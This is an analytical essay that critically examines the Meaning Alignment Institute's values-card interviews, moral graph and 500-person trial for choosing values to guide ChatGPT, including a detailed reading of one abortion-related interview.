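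In such cases the card may have little to do with the original slogan. The campaigner who loves the meetings would get a card about companionship, which could be accurate and acceptable to people on every side. But their agreement wouldn't show that the dispute about hierarchy was an illusion, because the card isn't about hierarchy.

### Brenda's bird and Carla's friends

Edelman offers two cases that don't fit his theory. In one, Brenda is drinking her morning tea and watching a bird on the feeder when she suddenly sees the bird as sharing with her a great project of exploring and representing what it is like to be alive. She finds this profoundly meaningful but has no idea how to make it happen again. Since she can't turn it into a policy, it doesn't count as one of her values under his theory.

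Carla (not the Carla who bought a car) is great at being vulnerable with her friends. She does it automatically, though she would agree that it has many benefits. Edelman doubts that she experiences it as meaningful. It isn't an attentional policy either, because it takes none of her attention. So a list of policies would leave out something meaningful in Brenda's life and something important in Carla's.

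Edelman replies that Brenda will probably learn to live out what began as a fleeting experience. In the June 2021 draft, she at first has only a new idea about something good. Later she starts approaching the world as an explorer of what it is to be alive, perhaps without a phrase for it, and this is both meaningful and wise. Eventually it takes no effort and stops feeling meaningful, though the feeling may return if she gets too busy with work or loses touch with her curiosity. Edelman calls meaning "the first derivative of a wise, good life", which roughly means that people find the most meaning in the parts of a good life they are still learning.

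This solves Brenda's problem by putting her in Carla's position. An interviewer could record her policy only in the middle stage, before it becomes automatic. Some people may never reach that stage because they can't repeat the experience. For example, someone who found it profoundly meaningful to sit with a dying parent may not have another chance to do so.

Edelman says that for everyone like Carla, somebody else still has to think about being vulnerable, so an interviewer who collects policies from a whole population will still find policies about vulnerability. This works reasonably well for a large survey, but it doesn't help when the interviewer wants to know about Carla herself. The interviewer also ends up learning about vulnerability from people who still find it difficult, and not from Carla, who may understand it best.

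Edelman gives another reason to keep the narrow definition. Because attention is limited, people have to decide what is worth giving up for each policy, and he thinks a listener really wants to hear about this judgement. Brenda hasn't yet had to make such a decision about her moment with the bird. Carla may have made hers years ago, and an interviewer could presumably ask her about it, but Edelman doesn't suggest this.

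Greenberg raised a related objection on the podcast after Edelman said that people experience meaning at the edge of their idea of a good life, often when they discover a new value. Greenberg replied that much of life's meaning is ordinary, like spending time with a child or petting a dog, and doesn't push any boundary. Edelman conceded that the value doesn't have to be new. He exercises regularly, often without paying attention to it, but it feels meaningful when he notices the vitality and sensuality of moving. By this account, petting a dog can also be a source of meaning whenever the owner is really attending to it.

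Greenberg also suggested a difference between people that is neither a source of meaning nor an ideological commitment. Some people he knows think it would be horrible to die instantly and painlessly, while others would mind only because of the effect on the people they left behind. Edelman said this didn't sound like a difference in values as he used the word. Greenberg would have to show that one of them would find some related choice meaningful, and Edelman tentatively suggested the choice to have oneself frozen after death. Edelman likes to look for values in people's behaviour because it provides a check on what they say, much as purchases provide a check on stated preferences. But a person can care a lot about staying alive without having made a meaningful choice about it, and Edelman's interviewer would then have nothing to record on a values card.

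## How an interview turns a first answer into a values card

Edelman's online textbook, *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, teaches people to run the interview by hand. In its *New rules for VETing*, a team questions one person as a game. Each player writes down the person's own words in three columns: the situation, what the person pays attention to in it, and what feels meaningful about doing so. The lead interviewer changes every five minutes or so. The first player who can join words from the three columns into a complete sentence interrupts and runs a "value check" to confirm that they have found a real value.

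In the main trial, GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the cards. A participant picked one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT and told the chatbot what a good reply should consider. The chatbot asked follow-up questions until it had a list of attentional policies. It was instructed to then check that these policies weren't merely a means to something else. GPT-4 turned the list into a card using a separate prompt, and the participant could ask for changes until the card seemed right.

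### The opening question

Klingefjord and colleagues chose the three questions to be divisive. One came from the Christian girl considering an abortion. In another, a parent asked how to make a 10-year-old behave who refused to do his homework and spent all his time at his computer. In the third, a user asked ChatGPT to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The interviewer asked participants what a response should take into account, rather than whether abortion is wrong or whether the rioters were patriots. On the abortion question, the first message ended, "Say what you think should be considered in the response." *OpenAI x DFT* explains that people will always disagree about exactly how a chatbot should reply, but can agree much more on what it should consider, which is a slightly more abstract question. For example, one parent might want to ban the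 computer and another might want to leave the boy alone, but both could want ChatGPT to find out why he hates his homework.

Many participants ignore the hint and instead say what the user should do or repeat a slogan, so the interview relies mainly on follow-up questions to draw out the values beneath their answers.

### Four kinds of follow-up

Suppose a participant picks the parenting question and answers, "Take the computer away until he's done his homework." The chatbot's instructions give it four strategies, which might lead to questions like these:

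| Strategy | When the chatbot uses it | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually first | When you've had to get a child to do something he didn't want to do, what did you look for in deciding how? |
| The good a rule protects | When the answer is a rule or slogan | What good thing does "homework before computer" make possible for the boy? |
| The person's history | When the person can't answer | Can you tell me about a time when you helped someone stick at something? What were you paying attention to? |
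| Role models | When the person can't think of a story | Who do you admire for the way they handle children? What would they notice here? |

The chatbot may need to use more than one of these strategies with a participant. Someone who defends the homework rule might say that it leads to better grades, which is a goal rather than a value, so the chatbot would have to ask why grades matter or try another strategy.

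The role-model question provides the weakest evidence of the four. The chatbot asks it when a participant can't remember acting on the value, even though values are supposed to be hard to fake because people act on them regularly. A man may admire his grandmother's patience with children, and describe it well, without ever having been patient himself. The card would then record what he would like to care about, which could still be useful for instructing a chatbot but is weaker evidence of how he lives.

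### Checking that a policy is not just a means

Edelman's four tests for a constitutive policy, such as whether the person would let a clone do it for them, would take a while to go through in a short chat. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *writing out a value* offers a quicker test. The person is probably describing a goal if the thing they attend to and what they find meaningful are related as cause and effect, and a real source of meaning if attending is itself a way of living out what they find meaningful.

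One father watches his son's grades so that the boy will get into a good school. His watching is a means to that end. Another father likes exploring things with his son and looks out for whatever makes the boy curious. When he notices it, he is already doing what he finds meaningful.

The same guide warns about answers that only describe removing an obstacle. "Not having to worry about how I look" doesn't count as a value, because it leaves out what the person finds meaningful once the worry is gone. The interviewer should ask how the person can be when they aren't worrying about their looks.

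The chatbot doesn't seem to have applied its check very strictly. One card from the trial, "Inspiring Discipline", lists role models who embody discipline, the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions, and "strategies for instilling discipline". People normally look for strategies because they want the result. The participant may have explained that looking for them is part of being a good parent, but it seems more likely that the check missed a means to an end.

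The Meaning Alignment Institute says the chatbot also checks that it isn't "incepting" values in people's minds or settling on a value that just sounds good. In the one conversation that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, the only clear check comes when the chatbot shows the participant her card and asks whether it is accurate.

### What is on a card

A card from the trial has a title, a one-sentence summary that begins "ChatGPT should", and a list of things to attend to. On the published cards, the list has three or four lines, each beginning with a capitalised word or phrase for what to look for. "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists *moments* when the user's eyes light up with interest, *signs* of genuine curiosity, and *opportunities* to guide the user towards their passions.

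*OpenAI x DFT* calls the lines on the list "evaluation criteria" and suggests that a human reviewer or another model could use them to score a chatbot's replies. A reviewer can tell fairly easily whether a reply guided someone towards something they are passionate about, but would find it much harder to judge whether the reply was "good for the boy".

But ChatGPT can't see anybody's eyes light up in a written conversation. That line makes more sense for a parent or teacher sitting beside the child, which is probably who the participant had in mind. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They ask people which values they would use themselves, but the best values for a language model may be different. They give the example of therapy, where an AI system's ideal role may differ from a human therapist's.

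The textbook's cards contain more and roughly follow the formula "In this context, attend to A, B and C, so that", followed by the source of meaning. The context matters because someone may want to be kind and gracious with friends but "ruthless and harsh" in a martial arts class. In the trial, a language model wrote the contexts separately, as short phrases such as "When motivation is an issue". Participants saw them later, when they compared cards.

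The trial's cards also have no "so that" clause to show why a participant wants something. One participant could want to ignite curiosity because she loves watching a child discover something, and another because curious children get better grades. Only the first is describing a source of meaning, but their cards might look the same, so a reader has to trust that the chatbot asked for their reasons.

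Values-Based Data Science & Design has a checklist for people who write cards by hand. It includes these tests:

- If someone slipped the card to a friend who was in the right situation but hadn't noticed, would the friend know exactly what to attend to?
- Could someone plan a party around the value just from reading the card?
- Is each line something the person wants to attend to, and not something to ignore or be free from?
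- Does the person live this way because it is part of a good life for them, and not because of a goal, a fear, an internalised norm or other people's expectations?
- Do the lines leave room for more than one context while still telling the person what to do?

The checklist also says clashing emotions in a person's story probably mean the story covers too much. The interviewer should then focus on one moment.

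Writing a card takes practice. The textbook suggests that readers think of a meaningful time, list what they were attending to, pick out the items that felt meaningful, and look for ones that belong together. It suggests doing this five or ten times. Participants in the trial hadn't practiced, so the chatbot did the sorting and writing for them.

### Keeping the political argument out

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* says participants should look for the wisest reply, which may not be the one they prefer or the one that helps their side. An interviewer can encourage this by asking what the chatbot should take into account and by moving the conversation from slogans to choices the participant has made.

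Klingefjord and colleagues give the slogan "Defund the Police" as an example. The chatbot would ask someone who says this about meaningful choices in their own life, and what they paid attention to when making them. This person has probably never set a police budget, but may have had to decide whether to call the police about neighbors shouting at each other. They might have listened for signs that somebody was in danger, or wondered whether they could calm things down themselves. A keen supporter of the police could have paid attention to the same things.

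Asking about people's own choices makes the conversation less political, partly by changing the subject. Someone may want to cut police budgets because of crime statistics, or because of what happened to a stranger in another city. None of their own choices would reveal that reason. They might get an accurate card about looking after neighbours, but it wouldn't include their view on police budgets or the reason for it.

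A language model writes the card's text, and the institute says the wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. Making a card widely acceptable can conflict with recording precisely what one person attends to. If a participant says "Jesus" and the model writes "religious beliefs", many more people can accept the card, but the participant may not have meant religious beliefs in general.

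On later screens, participants judge which cards are wise rather than which would benefit their group. The institute says it designed these steps to filter out disputes in which one side has to lose. It considers this filtering acceptable if most problems have solutions that work for everybody, and it recommends another method for problems that don't.

The institute's boldest claim is that the interview can get beneath "bad values" such as white supremacy to a motive the person endorses on reflection, such as "protecting my community".

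The interviewer would presumably ask a white supremacist about his own choices. He might describe checking on an elderly neighbour after a storm, or organising a street party. His card could then list neighbours who need help and chances to bring people together, and almost anyone could accept it.

The institute made this claim before the trial and didn't publish a conversation to support it. The only full conversation in the 2024 paper is about abortion. A committed racist might refuse such a card, or he might accept it and mean only his white neighbours. The card wouldn't reveal that he was excluding others, because it doesn't say who belongs to the community.

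That omission might be harmless or even useful for instructing a chatbot. A chatbot that looked for neighbours in need would presumably do so for users of any race. But his agreement wouldn't show that he became a white supremacist out of concern for his community. He may have learned his contempt for other people first, and thought about his neighbours only when the interviewer asked him for something more relatable.

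### How similar cards become one

The trial's final count of 85 distinct values from 500 people depended heavily on when two cards counted as the same. The software kept a pool of canonical cards, which started empty. When a participant finished the conversation, the software drafted a card without immediately showing it to them. It then searched the pool for similar cards by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It compared only the cards' attentional policies, not their titles or summaries.

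A language model then checked whether any of the similar cards described the same value. If one did, the participant saw that canonical card and said how well it represented what they cared about. If none did, the new card was added to the pool and could be matched with later participants.

In 2023 the institute said that two cards could count as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. By 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues required two cards to meet all four of these criteria:

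- Someone told to follow one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other.
- A person who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- If the lists differ at all, both people would call the difference an oversight and agree to update both cards in the same way.

These criteria are stricter than the 2023 rule. Two friends might always choose the same restaurant, one because it is quiet and the other because the waiters never rush anybody. They should keep separate cards because they attend to different things, even though their choices are the same.

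However, a language model judges the criteria about what people would feel or agree to by predicting their responses. The software checks a match by showing the later participant the canonical card, but it doesn't go back to ask the earlier participant whether the later draft captures their value too. So the first person to articulate a value largely decides how it is worded for everyone matched with it.

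Klingefjord and colleagues also checked the merged cards with participants after the process, and 95% felt that their card represented them well. They think further adjustments could raise this to 99%. They don't say how many people answered or how they worded the question.

The 95% is good evidence that merging rarely gave people a card they disliked, but weaker evidence that people sharing a card had the same value. A participant whose draft matched an existing card may have judged the canonical version without seeing their own. They would notice if it was plainly wrong, but could easily miss a line dropped from their draft. Showing them both cards and asking what the canonical one left out would have been a stricter test.

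### From "You would be committing murder" to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues print one conversation in full. It is with the participant whose first answer on the abortion question they rated most ideological, using a rating prompt. That answer ended, "You would be committing murder".

The chatbot summarised this as valuing life as sacred and acting in line with religious teachings, then asked for a personal story about a decision based on these values. She instead argued that God says "Thou shalt not kill", and that people in ancient times knew how to abort babies, but God never exempted babies from the law.

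The chatbot asked again, this time for a difficult decision that her faith had guided. She said she had once thought she was pregnant and, although she was already a Christian, would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. Her main example was a choice that her faith had not guided, and apparently one that she never had to make.

When the chatbot asked what stood out about that time, she said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. It asked what she attended to in such moments of reflection. She said she thinks of how others would feel instead of focusing only on herself. She also remembered how scared and worried she had been, and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions.

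This was probably the most useful answer in the interview, because it described things a person could attend to when making a hard decision. The chatbot repeated them back and asked whether they opened up new possibilities for her. She said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot then asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

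After these six rounds of questions, the chatbot showed her a card titled "Religious Adherence", with the summary that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. The card didn't mention other people's feelings, her fear or even the Bible. It also didn't mention the baby, whose pain, soul and death had been her main concern in her first message.

The chatbot's choice of questions may be partly responsible. The strategy for people who answer with a rule is to ask what good the rule protects, but the chatbot went straight to her personal history and never asked this about "Thou shalt not kill". If asked, she might well have talked about the baby. The chatbot also never directly asked whether following her faith was a means or an end. She could have said yes to feeling more confident whether or not she read the Bible for that benefit. The chatbot could have asked whether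 she would keep reading it if it made her less sure of herself.

### "Only with fellow Christians"

She first responded to the card with "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian. She explained that according to her Bible other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own.

The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her values and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. It said ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of users of other faiths. When it asked whether she was now satisfied with the card, she said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow "a false God and a false religion".

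So the chatbot said the purpose was to understand how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, and asked whether the card was accurate for those interactions. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and ended the interview.

What it had told her doesn't fit the project's purpose. *OpenAI x DFT* says the institute wanted one model that would work for Republicans, for Democrats and across cultures. Her card went into the shared moral graph, in a branch about religion, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't describe any step that reserved it for her own conversations or for Christians.

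A more charitable reading is that ChatGPT wouldn't use her card in every conversation, because each value in the graph applies only in certain contexts. But those contexts describe the situation, such as advising someone in distress, not who contributed the card. "Religious Adherence" would seem relevant when a Muslim asks for advice about a religious duty. The chatbot did at least say openly that ChatGPT would respect other people's religions, which was what she objected to.

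Klingefjord and colleagues regard the conversation as a success. They say the process gathered her constitutive attentional policies, and that the resulting value was already "a substantial reduction in ideology". The card is less ideological than her first message, but partly because it replaced her religion with religion in general, a change she rejected. Participants are supposed to be able to edit a card until they are satisfied, but she wanted one restriction, and the chatbot reassured her instead of adding it.

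Merging could make this worse. Suppose a devout Muslim produced a card with the same four lines, and he too wanted ChatGPT to encourage only people of his own faith. The language model would probably merge the two cards because their lines match exactly. The graph would then show both people agreeing that ChatGPT should help users follow their religion, when each thought it should refuse to help the other.

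### Testing the four lines

To count as part of a value, each line on her card should describe something that she attends to when making a choice, and that she considers attending to part of living well. Her own words support some lines better than others:

| Line on the card | Closest thing she said | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | The Bible tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance | Doubtful, because it mostly describes when the card applies |
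| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles | Consulting the Bible makes her more confident | Possibly, though she never mentioned loyalty or blessing |
| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | The girl should do what Jesus would want | Probably, if she sees obeying God as part of a good life |
| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | She once failed to consider the full outcome of her actions | Only if she isn't just trying to avoid those consequences |

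The line about actions has the strongest case for being on the card. Many believers regard obedience to God as part of living well, not as a way to get something. She had also changed her mind about abortion as her faith matured, so she probably wasn't just meeting other people's expectations. But the line would fail the textbook's test of slipping the card to a friend, because the friend would need to know what the religion teaches before they could look for anything, and friends of different religions might do opposite things.

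The line about consequences fits worst. If she obeys because she fears punishment, her obedience is a means of avoiding it, and the textbook's checklist specifically excludes living by a fear. She might instead mean that disobedience would damage her relationship with God, which could well be part of a good life for her, but the chatbot didn't ask. She had been talking about the outcome of her actions when she thought she was pregnant, whereas the card describes the consequences of breaking religious rules.

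Feelings can belong on a card, since "Embodied Authenticity" lists bodily sensations. In her case, though, the specific feelings first appeared in the finished text the chatbot showed her. She may have recognised them at once, since she replied "Yes exactly", but she was replying to the whole card and went straight on to the problem of other religions.

The interview contained enough for a different card, one that listed how other people would feel, signs that fear is making the decision, the full outcome for everyone involved, and what the Bible says about the situation. An atheist could use most of these, and they describe what to look for much more clearly than "actions that align with the user's religious beliefs". The chatbot would still have needed to ask about a decision in which she had paid attention to these things, because in the only decision she described, she hadn't. She might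 have objected to this card too, since it would still leave out the claim in her first message that abortion is murder.

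## The trial with 500 Americans

For its 2023 trial, the institute recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. It didn't match them by religion, which probably affects how people answer a question about a Christian girl and abortion.

After the interview about abortion, the disobedient boy or the January 6 weapons, participants looked at six cards and picked the ones they thought ChatGPT would be wise to use for their question. Then they read three short stories about people whose values had changed, judged whether those people had become wiser, and filled in a survey. All this took a median of 15 minutes.

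Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to produce what they call an alignment target, a data structure that a developer could use to train a model. They set six requirements for a good one and looked for evidence on each:

| Requirement | What it means | Main evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | It gives clear guidance in particular situations | A sample dialogue between one of the researchers and GPT-4 |
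| Generalisable | Values collected for one situation can guide a model in another | Participants' votes on cards written for other questions |
| Scalable | Adding more people produces wiser values | The changing rank of one card about abortion |
| Robust | Outsiders can't easily steer it | Survey answers from people whose first answers were ideological |
| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse the values | The survey, and two comparison groups |
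| Auditable | Anyone can trace a value back to the people who contributed it | The published graph and data |

### From two cards to an arrow

A collection of cards doesn't determine which one a chatbot should use when several apply. The moral graph is meant to solve this with arrows, each recording that participants judged one value wiser than another in a particular context. Klingefjord and colleagues define the graph as *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*), where *S* is the set of scenarios (here, the three questions), *C* the contexts, *U* the participants, *V* the values and *E* the arrows, or "edges".

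To find possible arrows, GPT-4 groups cards that could plausibly be less wise and wiser versions of each other. For each pair, it identifies what both values are about, what someone would understand better after moving from one to the other, and how each line of the less wise card would change. It then turns these notes into a story.

One pair from the parenting question was "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", in the context "When motivation is an issue". In GPT-4's analysis, both were about a sense of achievement and personal growth, and curiosity could drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. In the finished story, the narrator used to push themselves to stick to routines and often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator realised that curiosity works better and is more enjoyable.

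Participants answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the narrator had become wiser. They agreed that the narrator had, so the graph has an arrow from discipline to curiosity.

The story's narrator discovers a love of astronomy, but the parent who wrote to ChatGPT has a 10-year-old who won't do his homework. The boy spends all day at his computer and may already be very curious about things other than homework. A voter could easily agree that the narrator had learned something and still think the boy needs a firm bedtime and a homework rule.

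The question also doesn't match the researchers' definition of "wiser", which requires the new value to make the old one unnecessary. The narrator says there was no need for discipline, but participants judged only whether the narrator had become wiser. Someone who thinks a good astronomer needs both values could still answer yes. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the stories make it more likely, but don't guarantee, that people use "wiser" as the researchers define it.

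A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. It could probably have written a good story for the opposite change. Suppose a narrator spent years following every new enthusiasm and finishing nothing, until a piano teacher made her practise scales and she learned to play something she loved. Many people would say she had become wiser too. Klingefjord and colleagues list this among their limitations and say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could have tested this by giving some participants a story about moving from discipline to curiosity and others an equally good story about the reverse.

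Participants did not draw an arrow between every pair of good values. For example, they judged neither of two values, "Igniting Curiosity" and one about a healthy family environment, to be wiser than the other. The researchers call a move between these two a "shift in focus", because a parent who made it would have decided that something else mattered, without understanding the first value any better.

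### How many people agreed on each arrow

The rule for drawing an arrow seems to have changed. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues say they draw one if a majority of participants agree that one value is wiser than the other in that context. The earlier *OpenAI x DFT* describes a stricter rule. Of the four possible judgements (wiser, less wise, a parallel or unrelated concern, and unsure), the institute dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if the answers were too spread out. An arrow with eight yes answers, four no and three unsure would pass the 2024 rule but probably fail the earlier one.

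Numbers this small are realistic. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgements. The final graph has 100 arrows, so there were at most 15 judgements per arrow on average.

The sample of 500 was representative of Americans by age, sex and politics, but the group behind any one arrow, such as those 15 people, may not have been. The software gave participants the stories closest in theme to their own cards, so someone who had talked about discipline was more likely to judge a story about discipline. This is sensible if the aim is to ask people who have thought about the subject.

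### Counting indirect support

To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A card scores well if many cards point to it, especially if those cards score well themselves.

Suppose the graph also had an arrow from "Igniting Curiosity" to a third card, about finding out what is worrying the child. In a standard version of PageRank, each card starts with 0.15 and adds 0.85 times the score of any card pointing to it. A card that points to several others divides its score among them. "Inspiring Discipline" has no incoming arrows, so it scores 0.15. "Igniting Curiosity" scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.28, and the third card scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28, or about 0.39. The last two cards each have one incoming arrow, but the third ranks higher because its score also reflects the votes for curiosity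 over discipline.

The researchers compare this to hiring for an unusual job. An employer could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone to name the best person they know, then ask those people the same question, and so on. The second method is more likely to find a brilliant candidate few people have heard of.

But nobody in the example compared the third card with discipline. One group thought curiosity was wiser than discipline, and a different group thought asking about worries was wiser than curiosity. A parent in the first group might still choose discipline over a long talk about worries. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity. They think it holds for at least one step, and say it needs more research.

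### Where the conflicts went

The finished graph had 85 distinct values. Many people would expect a graph about abortion to be full of arrows pointing in opposite directions, but this one had only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting card. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in that cycle when they ranked the values. They say their process avoids conflict in four ways:

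- **Replacing slogans:** One side may be defending a slogan, and the value behind it may not conflict with the other person's value.
- **Separating contexts:** Two values may apply in different situations, such as when a user is in distress and when a user has a decision to make.
- **Finding a balancing value:** If two values really do conflict, both sides may agree that a third is wiser than either.
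- **Leaving it out:** If none of this works, the graph makes no recommendation between the two values. The researchers say they did this about 4% of the time.

The 4% is hard to match with the other figures. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and the institute dropped two of them, just under 3%, because people disagreed about the direction. That would leave 69 arrows, but the 2024 paper reports 100. The looser majority rule might explain the difference, or the institute may have counted more votes.

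Whichever figure is right, it covers only pairs that GPT-4 picked out as possible improvements. The 85 cards make 3,570 possible pairs, though many would combine cards from different questions. If GPT-4 found no plausible way for someone to move from one card to another, it wrote no story, and participants had no chance to disagree about that pair. The pairs without stories probably include some of the worst conflicts, because it is hard to connect two values that have nothing in common with a story about personal growth. So the low rate of conflict shows that people mostly agreed about the improvements GPT-4 suggested, not that only 3% or 4% of their values conflicted.

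*OpenAI x DFT* also reports that Republicans and Democrats produced slightly different cards but agreed in "many instances" that a third value was wiser than either of theirs. For example, participants thought it better to help a confused person engage with their confusion than to help them follow their intuition. They also preferred helping users find mentors or explore their options to giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and thought helping users think critically about those viewpoints was better still.

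To check for agreement across parties, the institute searched its data for cases where a Republican voted for one value, a Democrat voted for another, and both judged the same third value wiser. As described, one Republican and one Democrat would be enough for a match, and finding none would be surprising in a country with tens of millions of each. The share of each party that agreed with each arrow would be more convincing evidence. Others could calculate these shares from the institute's published data, but the groups for most arrows would be very small.

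### What participants said about it

Most participants liked the process. One wrote that they were "honored to be part of this process", and others asked to do more. These are the main figures from Klingefjord and colleagues and *OpenAI x DFT*:

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
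| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |

The researchers counted a survey answer of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. Republicans were even more likely than Democrats to endorse the values they had submitted and voted for, and to say that the process had clarified what mattered to them. They were also more willing to trust the process to create a wise version of ChatGPT. Democrats gained more respect for other participants than Republicans did.

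The 97% figure shows that GPT-4 can nearly always get from a first answer to a card, which is impressive because many people began with slogans or rules. The card may still be wrong, though, as "Religious Adherence" suggests.

*OpenAI x DFT* reports in its summary that participants gained respect for people "across the political divide". But it describes the survey question as being about other participants and their values, without mentioning politics. A values card doesn't show how its author votes, so a Democrat who admired a card about mentors might not have known that a Republican wrote it. It would be interesting to know whether participants would keep that respect after learning the author's politics.

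People answered these questions immediately after a friendly conversation in which a chatbot thanked them for sharing their thoughts. They might have felt differently a week later, or if they had seen their own card again among several others. *AI and My Values* (2026) used a stricter check on a different kind of value profile. The researchers drew profiles from people's chats with a language model and from their own reports, and made reversed versions of both. Participants then compared pairs of profiles without knowing which was which. The institute could have done something similar by mixing each participant's card with a plausible card from somebody else. If people felt equally well represented by a stranger's card, the 89.1% would mean much less.

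### What the 89% agreed to

Klingefjord and colleagues describe their fairness result in different ways, and the second version of their paper still contains these descriptions:

- The abstract says that 89% thought the final moral graph was fair, even if their value wasn't voted the wisest.
- The main text says participants saw their own value with two neighbours from the final graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They then said whether their value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed that it had.
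- An appendix says that people who had articulated a less wise value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own in 89% of cases.

The appendix cites the main text for its figure, so both probably report the same result. Only the main text explains what participants saw. They were most likely asked whether their own card's position was fair, and they judged it against two other cards, not the whole graph.

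Someone can think a result fair without agreeing with it, as people who lose elections often do. A father whose card was "Inspiring Discipline" might notice that most people preferred curiosity and accept that his card belonged below it, but still insist on homework before computer games.

The researchers rely on the stronger reading in several places. They say that even people whose first answers were ideological came to endorse the winning values, and they treat this as extra protection against slogans and rhetoric. They also suggest that people could check the moral reasoning of a system much wiser than themselves, because participants endorsed values that others had judged wiser than their own. Neither claim follows from participants calling their card's position fair. To test these claims, the institute would have to ask people directly which of the two values they would now use to make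 the choice.

### Ideological answers and satisfaction

Klingefjord and colleagues thought highly ideological people might find the interview dishonest, as if it were trying to convert them. They sorted people into three groups (not, slightly and very ideological) using the language model's ratings of how ideological their first answers were, then compared the groups' answers to the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?"

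They found no correlation between beginning with slogans and how well represented people felt. This is a good sign for the interview, because the comparison should have revealed it if the chatbot had regularly annoyed committed believers or given them cards they hated.

But when almost everybody gives a high score, groups have little room to differ. The question also covers the values people voted for, so somebody who submitted a poor card could have answered yes because they liked the other cards they had chosen.

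The researchers present this result as evidence of robustness, which they define as how hard it would be for a resourceful outsider to influence the graph, but the trial didn't include anyone trying to do that. In a proper test, half the participants might watch a persuasive campaign video about abortion before the interview, and the researchers would then check whether their cards and votes differed from the others'. Klingefjord and colleagues do say they mean robustness against well-meaning ideological people, and that malicious people would require other measures.

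### The comparison with pol.is

An 89% satisfaction rate is hard to interpret without knowing how satisfied people would have been with an alternative. So Klingefjord and colleagues ran two comparison groups of 300 people each, sampled in the same way to represent the US. Both groups used pol.is, the website that Collective Constitutional AI had used, where people submit short statements and vote on one another's.

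| | Replication group | Abortion group |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Help pick rules for an AI chatbot | Help decide how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl |
| Statements to start from | The first 25 used in Collective Constitutional AI | The first 25 chat responses from the institute's own trial |

The institute's process scored higher than pol.is on every survey question the researchers considered relevant. This is the trial's best evidence that people prefer the process to an existing alternative. The abortion group makes that evidence more convincing because, without it, the difference might just mean that people enjoy discussing a real dilemma more than writing rules for a chatbot.

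It is less clear what made the difference. People in the main trial chose which question to discuss, while the pol.is groups had no choice. People in the main trial also talked about their own lives with a chatbot that kept asking what mattered to them, and they could correct its summary. Someone on pol.is could spend the whole session voting on strangers' opinions. Most people would probably feel better represented after the conversation, even if the chatbot weren't designed to elicit attentional policies.

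Another comparison group could have separated these explanations. GPT-4 could have interviewed people just as warmly about how they wanted ChatGPT to reply, written up their preferences, and let them edit the result. If those people were as satisfied as the ones with values cards, their satisfaction would be due to the interview rather than the theory of values. The theory would still matter for the graph, because preferences might be much harder to combine than values.

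### People with experience of the question

The researchers also hoped that people who knew most about a subject would have more influence, without anyone choosing experts in advance. To test this, they had a language model search for conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. It found 60 such conversations, which had produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them, or about 13.

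As Klingefjord and colleagues counted votes from more participants, "Informed Autonomy" rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of direct votes. They take this as some evidence that the graph brings out expertise that ordinary voting would miss.

The example shows that the two ways of counting can give different results, but it isn't strong evidence that PageRank found the experts. About 47 of the 60 conversations led to other cards. The woman who argued that abortion was murder would probably be among the 60, because she said she would once have had an abortion. Her card, "Religious Adherence", lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. If experience makes someone an expert, she was probably one too, and her value fell while another expert's rose.

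"Informed Autonomy" may also have been popular with people who had never faced the decision. A better test would track all 20 values and check whether they tended to rise more than the values of people without that experience. According to the abstract, expert values "often" rise to the top, but the researchers show the ranking over time only for "Informed Autonomy".

### Plans for a larger trial

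Nobody in the trial used a chatbot that followed the moral graph. The closest example to that is the sample dialogue, in which one of the researchers played a parent whose child didn't want to take his Ritalin. GPT-4 picked suitable cards from the graph and used them to write its replies. *OpenAI x DFT* warns that participants judged only the process, and that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some of them disliked. The Christian participant, for example, might feel less well represented if she saw ChatGPT helping a Buddhist follow his religion.

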